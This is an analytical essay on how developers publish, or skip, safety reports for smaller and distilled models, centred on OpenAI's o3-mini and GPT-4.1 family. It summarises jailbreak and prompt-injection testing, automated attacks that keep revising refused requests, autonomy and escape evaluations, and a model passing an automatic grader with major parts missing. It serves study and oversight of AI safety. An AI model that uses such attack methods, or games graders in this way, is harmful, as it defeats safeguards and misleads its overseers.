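# Safety Reports for Smaller, Cheaper and Distilled AI Models

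## What safety reports are and how smaller models are made

AI developers sell their models in families. A family includes a flagship, which is the company's most capable model of that generation, and faster, cheaper versions with names such as mini, nano, flash, lite or haiku. Developers usually publish a safety report with the flagship, describing which dangers they tested for, what they found and which safeguards they added. OpenAI and Anthropic call this report a system card, and Google calls it a model card. Some of the cheaper versions get a full report of their own, some get a supplement to the flagship's report, and some get nothing.

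A developer releasing a cheaper model can test it from scratch or argue that its tests of a more expensive model already cover anything the cheaper one could do. OpenAI faced this choice when it released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, a month after publishing a long report on its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives Terra's price as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, tokens being the chunks of text a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, the model performs on par with Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks, at a tenth of the price per token. But Terra fails about half the tasks in a hard coding benchmark, and OpenAI still recommends Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol for the most complex coding. OpenAI published a supplement to its Astra report, *Addendum to GPT-6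 Astra System Card* (2026), with separate chapters for Terra on subjects including jailbreaks, health and alignment.

### What a report contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a safety report can cover. The early chapters cover the model's responses to requests for forbidden material, its treatment of users under 18, and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (malicious instructions, often hidden in a web page or file, that divert the model from the user's task). The next chapters cover health, hallucinations and alignment, including whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving its users. Two outside organizations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, contributed alignment evaluations. The chapter on severe risks, which OpenAI calls Preparedness, begins on page 71.

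Most of the early material consists of content-safety tests, which measure how often a model produces content its developer forbids, such as hate speech or sexual content involving minors. The tester sends difficult prompts and counts the bad answers. These tests assess the behaviour of the model that customers will use, including its refusals.

Severe-risk tests measure whether a model could help cause mass harm, mainly through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from ideation to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Some of the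 testing is automated. The rest, which OpenAI calls deep dives, takes time and money because it can involve expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful abilities), laboratory studies and outside evaluators.

Developers often publish content-safety results for a small variant but no severe-risk results specific to it. Cost is part of the reason, but there is also an argument for the practice. Refusals come from each model's own safety training, so a flagship's refusal to write hate speech proves little about a smaller model that was trained differently. The developer has to run those tests again, as OpenAI did for two cheaper models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Dangerous capability seems easier to infer from the flagship's results. If the flagship cannot help a novice build a weapon even with its refusals disabled, a weaker variant presumably cannot either.

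A conclusion of this kind is an inherited assessment, a judgment about one model's risk based on tests of a related model. It depends on the smaller model being less capable in the particular skill under test, and a lower score on a general benchmark is weak evidence for that. Once the flagship proves dangerous, its results can no longer be used to show that the smaller model is safe. The developer must then either give the smaller model the flagship's safeguards or test it and show that it falls short of the dangerous level.

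### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical area if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. Critical marks a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by being able to find and exploit unknown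 flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while most other developers do not.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the company's flagship, Astra, as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Terra, a cheaper model, followed in October with the same rating. Help Net Security reports that Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra.

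OpenAI's framework covers a new or changed release if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with in a safeguards report. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and "distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, if a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

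The exemption is somewhat circular, because it applies as long as capability has not jumped, and the surest way to find that out is to measure the small model. The footnote also doesn't cover models derived from a parent at High or Critical, which by late 2026 is the case that matters. Only the general rule applies to those models, and under it the parent's safeguards report may be enough. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but doesn't say whether a cheap variant is one. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. These rules date from April 2025 and may not last, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising them.

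### How developers make a small model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Every parameter adds to the computation needed for each token, so a model with fewer parameters, or with parameters stored at lower precision, costs less to run. Developers can make such models in several ways.

| Method | What the developer does | What remains of the larger model's weights |
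|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller network | Builds a network with fewer parameters and trains it from the beginning | Nothing; this is a new model |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger model | Nothing, as a rule; the student has weights of its own |
| Pruning | Deletes the parameters or whole layers that contribute least, then usually retrains the rest | A part, which retraining alters |
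| Quantization | Stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16 | All of them, in rounded form |
| Reinforcement learning on a small base | Takes an already trained small model and rewards it for correct answers, for example in mathematics or code | Nothing; the starting point is the small model |

Distillation needs a closer look, because the word covers two procedures. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token: the teacher might give 0.90 to Canberra, 0.07 to Sydney and the remaining 0.03 to everything else. The developer can let the teacher write out an answer and train the student to reproduce that text. This is distillation on outputs. Or the developer can train the student to match the whole list of probabilities. In that case training reduces, at each position in the text, the quantity

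Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it reaches zero only when student and teacher agree exactly. With enough sampled text, training on outputs pushes the student towards the same target, but it gets there more slowly. A single sampled "Canberra" carries no trace of the fact that Sydney was the runner-up.

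A developer can match probabilities only if it has access to the teacher's full predictions, which in practice means the teacher must be its own model or one whose weights are public. Distillation on outputs requires only the teacher's answers, so a company can distil a competitor's model through the competitor's paid service.

How well a flagship's test results apply to a smaller model depends a good deal on how the smaller model was made. A quantized model is the flagship with rounding errors, so tests of the flagship are good evidence about it, although rounding can slightly change its behaviour, including its refusals. Pruning and retraining change a model more. A distilled student resembles its teacher only as far as the training examples convey the teacher's behaviour, so it may pick up a skill without the refusals that accompanied it. The distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1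 provide evidence on whether this happens. Reinforcement learning can make a small model much better in one field than its size would suggest. Developers also combine methods. For example, one might prune a flagship, distil the original into the pruned model, and quantize the result.

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these happened. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the two cheaper models were trained "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", which could describe either distillation or training from scratch. Developers also rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders usually can't calculate a model's capability density (its capability per parameter). When they call a model small, they are usually guessing from its name and price.

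A model's price is not a reliable indicator of its size. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and Luna $0.10, in each case half the predecessor's price or less. OpenAI credited the cuts to improvements in inference (running the model) and caching (reusing earlier computation), so a low price may reflect efficient serving as much as a small network. A low-priced model can also have many users. ChatGPT's free users get Luna, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*.

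### The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024

Developers are expected to publish safety reports in large part because of two sets of voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first on 21 July 2023, at the request of the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the pledge, they promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the model's safety evaluations (covering dangerous capabilities as far as the company could responsibly disclose them), its significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

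It is unclear whether small variants are "within scope". The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists examples of that frontier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, most small variants on sale in 2026 probably qualify, since they outperform GPT-4. If it means the day of release, a small variant almost never qualifies, because the same company has usually already released a stronger flagship. In 2023 the two readings gave the same answer. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out at the time that the pledge did not cover systems as capable as GPT-4 or less capable (CNAS, 2023). Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also singled out the explicit focus on frontier models. The restriction made sense when the most powerful model was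 the obvious source of new danger, but it fits badly when a cheap model with nearly the flagship's ability comes out a few weeks later.

The second set came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They committed to publish safety frameworks, to assess their frontier models before deployment, and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. The definition of frontier AI is wider than the 2023 one because it includes general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A small variant that matches the flagship could count. But the text gives no benchmark or margin, so Terra, which matches Astra on one set of tasks but trails it on hard coding, might or might not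 count.

The Seoul text is also less strict about what a company should tell the public. It affirms the practice of reporting capabilities and limitations, but lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It does not call for a separate document for each model, so a supplement to the flagship's report, or a paragraph inside it, would arguably be enough.

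Neither text sets a deadline for publication, which led to a dispute even over a flagship model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet, and had published no model card by 9 April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged the model "almost certainly" within the scope of the 2023 pledge and reported critics' view that Google had broken its word. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. The developer of a small variant can also argue that the pledge never covered the model, as OpenAI soon did for the GPT-4.1 family, which it released without a report in April 2025.

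The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. OpenAI now argues that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asks for mandatory national rules in the United States based on capability.

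## o3-mini: a small model with a full report of its own

OpenAI published a full safety report for o3-mini, a small model, less than three months before it released the GPT-4.1 family without one. The *o3-mini System Card* (2025) runs to 37 pages and is dated 31 January 2025, the day of the model's release. OpenAI trains o-series models such as o3-mini by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It described o3-mini as a faster model that was particularly good at coding. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, who tested the model before release, expected it to cost a fraction of what its predecessors did and to reach millions of users.

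OpenAI did not launch the larger o3 until 16 April 2025, so in January it had no published report on a flagship model of the same generation to rely on. The closest was its report on o1, the larger model of the previous generation. OpenAI tested o3-mini separately, though it could have argued that o1's results covered the new model as well.

### The first Preparedness scorecard

OpenAI assessed o3-mini under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it replaced in April 2025. That version covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to improve itself, acquire resources or copy itself out of its developer's control. OpenAI rated each risk Low, Medium, High or Critical. According to the system card's web page, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score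 after mitigation was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below.

"Mitigation" means safety training and other safeguards. OpenAI tested both the version of o3-mini that customers received and a pre-mitigation version, which it had trained to help even with dangerous requests and never released. In principle, good safeguards could lower a model's rating from High to Medium and make it releasable, but the Safety Advisory Group gave both versions of o3-mini the same ratings as a precaution.

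o3-mini scored Medium for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. The CBRN rating meant that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI judged that it could not enable non-experts to do so, because they would still lack the laboratory skills. On persuasion, the model wrote arguments about as convincing as those people write, but no better than the best human writers.

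o1 had the same ratings in three of the four categories. The exception was autonomy, where OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of December 2024 had rated o1 Low. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 had also given Low to two earlier models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI called o3-mini "the first model to reach Medium risk on Model Autonomy". The new rating did not stop the release, since Medium was still deployable. OpenAI did list some new precautions, including work on how a model might escape its control or improve itself, in preparation for stronger models.

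### The autonomy tests

OpenAI gave most weight to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The model receives a code repository and a description of a problem, then writes a patch without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI also used 18 coding problems and 97 multiple-choice questions from its own interviews for research engineers. MLE-bench is a harder test made up of 75 past machine-learning contests from Kaggle. The model has 24 hours to build and train a solution, and its score is the share of contests in which it would have won at least a bronze medal.

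| Test | o3-mini | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with the same supporting software for all models | 39% | 48% | 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's internal tools | 61% | Not run | Not run |
| Interview coding problems | 92% | Lower than o3-mini | 10 points below o1 |
| Interview multiple choice | Level with o1 | About 18 points above GPT-4o | About 60% |
| MLE-bench, ten attempts | Below 27% | About 24% | Lower than o1 |

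Some of the figures for o1 and GPT-4o come from the two 2024 reports, so small differences mean little. o1's SWE-bench score was 41% in December and 48% in the o3-mini card, possibly because OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. o1-preview had the best MLE-bench result, ahead of both o1 and o3-mini, with medals in 37% of the contests.

OpenAI attributed o3-mini's Medium rating in particular to its results on SWE-bench. But with the same supporting software, o3-mini scored nine points lower than o1. It reached 61% only with internal tools for editing and debugging files, and OpenAI got that score with a slightly different version from the one it released. OpenAI didn't run o1 with those tools, and had noted in December that o1 did not support code execution or file editing. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much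 from the tools.

The Medium rating still seems right to me by the framework's own standard, which is what a model can do when testers get the best out of it.

With tools, o3-mini scored highest on this benchmark of all the models compared in its report. If OpenAI had carried over o1's Low rating, it would have underrated o3-mini by its own standard. So a small variant can rank above its larger predecessors in one risk category, although o1 might also have reached Medium with equivalent tools.

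The evidence that o3-mini fell short of High was mixed. A High rating required skill at real machine-learning research, which OpenAI tested partly by asking models to reproduce code changes its own employees had made. o3-mini scored 0%, the lowest of the models tested. OpenAI suspected that the model was getting the format for calling tools wrong, since it kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist. That kind of failure is weak evidence about research ability, and a developer who fixed the format might get a very different score. Other results do support a rating below High. The model's MLE-bench scores were modest, and it could not consistently complete longer tasks such as setting up a server to run another AI model. It sometimes passed the automatic grader on these tasks, but when OpenAI's staff checked by hand, they found major parts missing. In several attempts, it had used an easier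 model than the one the task specified.

### Ahead of o1 in some skills and behind in others

o3-mini's results on the other severe-risk tests were uneven too. In biology, OpenAI asked 46 experts to compare answers from models with answers from human specialists. The pre-mitigation o3-mini beat both o1 and the human baseline on accuracy, clarity and ease of carrying out the procedure in a laboratory. Yet it trailed o1 on multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, with 53% against 59%, and did about 10% worse on specialist questions about radiological and nuclear weapons.

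OpenAI also gave seven biologists a week with the pre-mitigation model, and all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone for answering questions about biological threats. Ten radiological and nuclear experts held 123 conversations with it. They initially rated eight of the conversations High, but additional reviewers lowered all eight to Medium or Low.

In cybersecurity, o3-mini solved 21% of professional-level hacking challenges, compared with 13% for o1 in December on a slightly older set. OpenAI rated both models Low in this category. The persuasion results were more mixed. In a simulated con, where a model tries to persuade GPT-4o to hand over money, the pre-mitigation o3-mini got a payment in 79% of conversations, more than any other model tested. But when people compared short political messages, they preferred GPT-4o's to o3-mini's.

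### Refusals and jailbreaks

On OpenAI's standard content-safety test, o3-mini, o1-mini and GPT-4o almost always avoided unsafe answers. On a harder set of prompts, o3-mini gave acceptable answers 90% of the time, o1-mini 93% and GPT-4o 80%. Safety training made a large difference in some categories. On the hard prompts about sexual exploitation, for example, the share of safe answers rose from 52% before mitigation to 93% after.

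OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongReject, an academic benchmark that measures how well a model withstands the most effective tenth of attacks on each prompt. o3-mini scored 0.73, about the same as o1-mini and roughly twice GPT-4o's 0.37. In a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, human attackers succeeded on average in 3.6% of attacks on o3-mini, compared with 1.9% on o1, its larger predecessor.

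Even in this report, a small part of the assessment is inherited from an earlier version of the model. OpenAI ran the contest, the other outside red-teaming and two persuasion tests on a near-final version of o3-mini, then judged that the conclusions held for the released version. The two versions shared a base model and differed only in small adjustments at the end of training, so this inference is much more reliable than one from a flagship to a separately trained small model.

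Arrieta and colleagues ran an outside check on the refusals. They used an automated tool to write 1,260 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over 14 subjects, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, and sent the same prompts to o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.19%) and 151 from DeepSeek-R1 (11.98%).

The comparison overstates o3-mini's safety advantage over DeepSeek's model. OpenAI had given the researchers early access to a test version, and its service apparently blocked 565 of the prompts, or 44.8%, before they reached the model. The researchers counted those as safe. Excluding them raises o3-mini's rate of unsafe answers to about 2.2%, and the blocked prompts may well have been the most dangerous ones. The researchers ran DeepSeek's model on their own server with no such filter, using the 70-billion-parameter version because their hardware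 could not handle the largest one. The study is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's whole service than about o3-mini itself. The researchers also used the older GPT-3.5 to judge the answers and checked by hand only those it marked unsafe or uncertain, so they may have missed some unsafe answers from both models.

### Small models that shared a report

OpenAI's other small reasoning models of the period shared a report with a larger model. o1-mini appeared alongside o1-preview in OpenAI's September 2024 system card, with its own scores on most tests, which were sometimes close to or above the larger model's. On SWE-bench Verified, the released o1-mini solved 36% of the problems, while a near-final o1-preview solved 28% and the final version solved 41%.

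Testing o1-mini separately also exposed a weakness. It scored 0.83 on StrongReject, an academic benchmark, and o1-preview scored 0.84. But when outside testers used automated methods that kept revising a refused request until it worked, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. Relying on o1-preview's results, or on StrongReject alone, would have made o1-mini seem far more robust than it was.

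Some of the work covered only the larger model, o1-preview. Six biologists spent a week with it, but OpenAI reported no equivalent exercise for o1-mini. OpenAI also searched only o1-preview's responses for signs of deception. It still gave the two models identical risk ratings. When OpenAI released the full o1 in December, the new card repeated the September content-safety figures for o1-mini and referred readers to the earlier card for o1-mini's severe-risk tests.

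o4-mini shared OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) with o3 in April 2025, the first card under version 2 of the framework. OpenAI again listed the small model's results separately for forbidden content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. The two models refused harmful requests at similar rates, but o4-mini gave false answers to 48% of a set of questions about people, against 33% for o3. It was also easier to turn against its instructions. In one test, OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor and not reveal the solution, and then had a simulated user try to trick it. o3 held out 91% of the time and o4-mini 69%.

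Outside evaluators had access to both models. METR estimated that o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that o4-mini could do the same for tasks of about an hour and a quarter. OpenAI concluded that neither model reached High in any category. Although o4-mini shared a report with o3, its behaviour and its ability to work alone were measured separately, and the gap in ability was much smaller than one would expect from the name "mini".

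## GPT-4.1, mini and nano: released without a report

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in three sizes (the full model, mini and nano) and published no system card for any of them. At first only developers could use the models, through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. All three accept text and images and answer in text. Unlike o3-mini, they answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. According to *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, the company disclosed neither their parameter counts nor their training methods, so outsiders can't tell whether mini was distilled from GPT-4.1 or trained separately.

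GPT-4.1 was a clear improvement on GPT-4o, which many business customers already used. VentureBeat reported that it scored 21.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5 points higher on an instruction-following test. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens, and GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.40.

A day after the release, OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would therefore get no separate system card.

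Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher and one of two critics quoted in the same article, called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency and for describing a company's testing. He said they were voluntary and each company could decide whether and when to publish them. He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule. TechCrunch also cited OpenAI's own statements to governments, including one before the UK's 2023 AI summit that called system cards "a key part" of the company's approach to accountability.

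Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model can pose a higher risk. His argument is stronger for GPT-4.1 than for mini or nano, while Adler's point about transparency applies to all three.

OpenAI's recent practice also fit poorly with Amdo's explanation. GPT-4.5, another model without a reasoning stage, received a system card in February 2025, although VentureBeat notes that it did worse than the o-series at mathematics and coding. o3-mini, a small model, also had a full report. OpenAI was replacing GPT-4.5 with the GPT-4.1 family, so developers who followed its advice to switch moved from a model with a safety report to one without.

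On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all users, including those on the free plan, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* also reported. Michelle Pokrass, who leads post-training research at OpenAI, said the company had planned to keep GPT-4.1 in the API but users had asked for it. OpenAI still did not publish a system card. On the same day, it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores.

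### Heidecke's defence

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered the critics in a post on X. His defence had three premises:

1. GPT-4.1 introduces no new modality, meaning no new type of input or output such as speech or video.
2. It introduces no new way of interacting with the model.
3. It does not surpass o3 in intelligence.

This justifies omitting a system card only if we also assume that a model meeting these conditions raises no safety question that needs its own report.

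The claim about modalities is true of both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already accepted text and images. OpenAI could therefore reuse its existing tests, but that doesn't show how the new models scored on them.

In ChatGPT, people interacted with the models as they had with earlier ones, typing into the same window under the same length limits, from 8,000 tokens on the free plan to 128,000 on Pro. The API did offer a new way of interacting, because both GPT-4.1 and mini could take in about a million tokens at once, enough for a whole codebase or a large set of contracts. An input that long also gives an attacker more room to hide a malicious instruction. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4.1 performed worse on extremely large inputs, and a system card would have been a natural place to report whether it also refused harmful requests less reliably.

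The argument depends mostly on the comparison with o3, but no o3 results had been published when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4.1 on 14 April. OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days later, so the results were public by the time GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May. By then, OpenAI had concluded that o3 was below the High threshold in every category.

From then on, the inference is reasonable for severe risks. There is some doubt about GPT-4.1, because OpenAI published no severe-risk results for it and, as o3-mini's mixed results had shown, dangerous skills do not rise evenly with general ability. Mini was weaker than GPT-4.1 and so presumably further below o3 in ability, which makes the case for applying o3's severe-risk results to mini stronger.

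But o3's results don't show whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini will refuse a harmful request, because those models had their own safety training. o3 also has a reasoning stage that the GPT-4.1 models lack. After Anthropic later tested several OpenAI models, OpenAI wrote that reasoning models such as o3 had proved robust, and that this highlighted how useful reasoning is for safety as well as capability.

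Heidecke's argument also leaves out how many people use a model. By its logic, OpenAI could give a weaker model to every free ChatGPT user without a report, provided that a stronger model with a report was on sale somewhere. That is defensible for severe risks, because someone trying to build a weapon would pick the most capable model available, so the danger depends mainly on that model. But the number of ordinary failures grows with use. If a model gives a harmful answer in one difficult conversation out of a thousand, ten times as many of those conversations produce ten times as many harmful answers, so a weak model with many users can do more of this kind of damage than a flagship with few.

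Persuasion is another risk that grows with a model's audience. OpenAI rated o3-mini on persuasion in January, but it no longer treated persuasion as a severe risk in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published the day after GPT-4.1's release, and left the category out. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change at the time. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. Free users would therefore not have learned how persuasive mini was, even from a full set of tests under the new framework.

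### What the hub published

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers four kinds of test, which measure whether a model produces forbidden content, whether it withstands jailbreaks, how often it gets facts wrong, and whether it follows OpenAI's and the developer's instructions over the user's when they conflict.

Heidecke had also said that GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard safety tests. VentureBeat reported GPT-4.1's scores from the hub. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* had given GPT-4o's scores on the same kinds of test. A perfect score on each test is 1.

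| Test | GPT-4.1, May 2025 | GPT-4o, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers, standard prompts | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Avoids unsafe answers, harder prompts | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Withstands jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed the tests or the version of GPT-4o between January and May. It suggests that GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o on ordinary refusals and slightly better on the harder prompts, but worse on StrongReject, where it also scored below GPT-4o mini, a cheaper and older model.

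GPT-4.1 scored much higher, at 0.96, on jailbreaks collected from human testers. VentureBeat took this as a sign of robust safety in typical use. That may be right for most users, but the StrongReject score, which counts only the strongest attacks, is closer to what a persistent attacker would find.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on conflicts between the user and the system message (the standing instructions for a conversation). This means it failed to put the system message first in roughly three conflicts out of ten. Businesses that build a chatbot on the model rely on the system message to keep it on task.

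VentureBeat gave no scores for mini or nano, so coverage of the hub had the least information about the model that free users received. GPT-4.1's scores are a poor substitute, since in the o3 and o4-mini card the smaller model was noticeably easier to turn against its instructions than the larger one.

A system card describes a model at launch, whereas OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, which could reveal a model getting worse after a change. But OpenAI also replaces tests once they stop separating good models from bad ones, so the hub may be less useful as a record of what the company knew at release.

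The hub also contains much less than a system card. It has no severe-risk tests, no account of outside red-teaming and no reasons for releasing the model. It covers only text, although GPT-4.1 also accepts images. OpenAI described the scores as a "snapshot" and advised readers to consider them alongside its system cards and Preparedness assessments, but it had published neither for GPT-4.1.

### Tests by outside companies

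The best-known outside test came from SplxAI, an AI red-teaming company. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, SplxAI set up a financial adviser chatbot with a system prompt containing 11 security directives against problems such as leaking data, inventing facts and producing harmful content. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with the same prompt they had used for GPT-4o.

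Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. The researchers then added OpenAI's advice on prompting GPT-4.1 to their existing prompt, but this did not solve the problem and in some cases raised the error rate. They got better results only by writing a new prompt of almost 1,400 words from scratch, which took four to five hours.

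The finding is narrower than "three times less safe" suggests, because it covers one imaginary chatbot and counts going off topic together with misuse. The ratio also doesn't show how often either model failed, and a rise from 1% to 3% would matter less to most businesses than a rise from 10% to 30%. SplxAI also has a commercial interest in the result, because companies that believe an upgrade has broken their safeguards are likely to buy red-teaming.

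Still, the result fits GPT-4.1's middling score on conflicts between system message and user. Customers needed to know that safeguards written for GPT-4o did not carry over to the model OpenAI was marketing as its successor. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, said GPT-4.1 worked well on specific tasks but that it was very hard to spell out everything it must not do. He expected many businesses to upgrade because OpenAI kept comparing the two models, and a company without security specialists would probably reuse its old prompt. Heidecke's comparison with o3 does not help such a company, which needs to know how GPT-4.1 differs from GPT-4o.

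Two other companies tested mini itself. Promptfoo's *GPT-4.1 mini Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 25.9% across 39 test categories and rates three of the problems as critical. The categories included prompt injection, legal compliance and brand damage, so the average is a poor measure of any one danger. Promptfoo, too, sells security testing.

0DIN, which keeps a public scoreboard of models' resistance to jailbreaks, gives GPT-4.1 mini a risk score of 36.7%, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4o mini, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The scores aren't directly comparable, because 0DIN picks the attacks at random and the two models faced different ones. A single family of attacks accounted for 14 of the 16 evaluations of GPT-4.1 mini, but only three of the 16 for GPT-4o mini. The gap is a reason to test both models on the same attacks, but it doesn't by itself show that GPT-4.1 mini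 is easier to jailbreak.

All three tests came from the security industry, and none measured severe risks. They are relevant to the part of a safety report where OpenAI could least easily rely on its results for o3.

### The scope clause, applied to GPT-4.1 mini

When CyberScoop asked about the missing report, OpenAI's spokesperson cited the rule in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on which models it covers. OpenAI dated that version 15 April 2025, but on the day it released GPT-4.1, the published framework was still the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

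The spokesperson also pointed out that the 2023 pledge covers only models above the "current" frontier. OpenAI must be reading "current" to mean at the time of release, since GPT-4.1 easily outperformed the models that existed when the pledge was made in July 2023.

OpenAI's strongest models were still below High in April 2025, so GPT-4.1 mini almost certainly had no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and the framework's general rule did not cover it. It is less clear whether the framework's four examples of covered deployments include it.

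| Example in the framework | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model released to the public | No, according to OpenAI | No, on the same reasoning |
| An agentic system that substantially advances the frontier | No | No |
| A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model | Arguable, on the move into ChatGPT | Arguable, on the move to all ChatGPT users |
| An incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" gain in capability | Possible, given the gain in coding | Unknown |

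The framework lists o1 and o3 as frontier models but never defines the term, so OpenAI can decide that a model is not a frontier model without having to show that it falls below a specific threshold.

The move into ChatGPT gave both models a much larger audience. But OpenAI's examples of a significant change are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding major features, all of which alter what a person can do with a model or how much control OpenAI keeps over it. A larger audience changes neither, so I would not expect these examples to cover mini's move into ChatGPT.

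The rule on updates and distilled models depends on the word "unexpectedly". A gain of 21.4 points on a coding benchmark is significant by most standards, but if OpenAI had forecast it, the rule as written would not apply. OpenAI doesn't publish its forecasts, so outsiders can't check. If OpenAI distilled mini from GPT-4.1, the footnote exempting distilled models would apply only if OpenAI had found GPT-4.1 to be below High, and OpenAI published no such finding.

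On balance, OpenAI seems to have followed its framework in leaving mini out. That doesn't answer the critics, because the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that is easy to jailbreak may never come close to causing harm on that scale, but its users should still know about the weakness.

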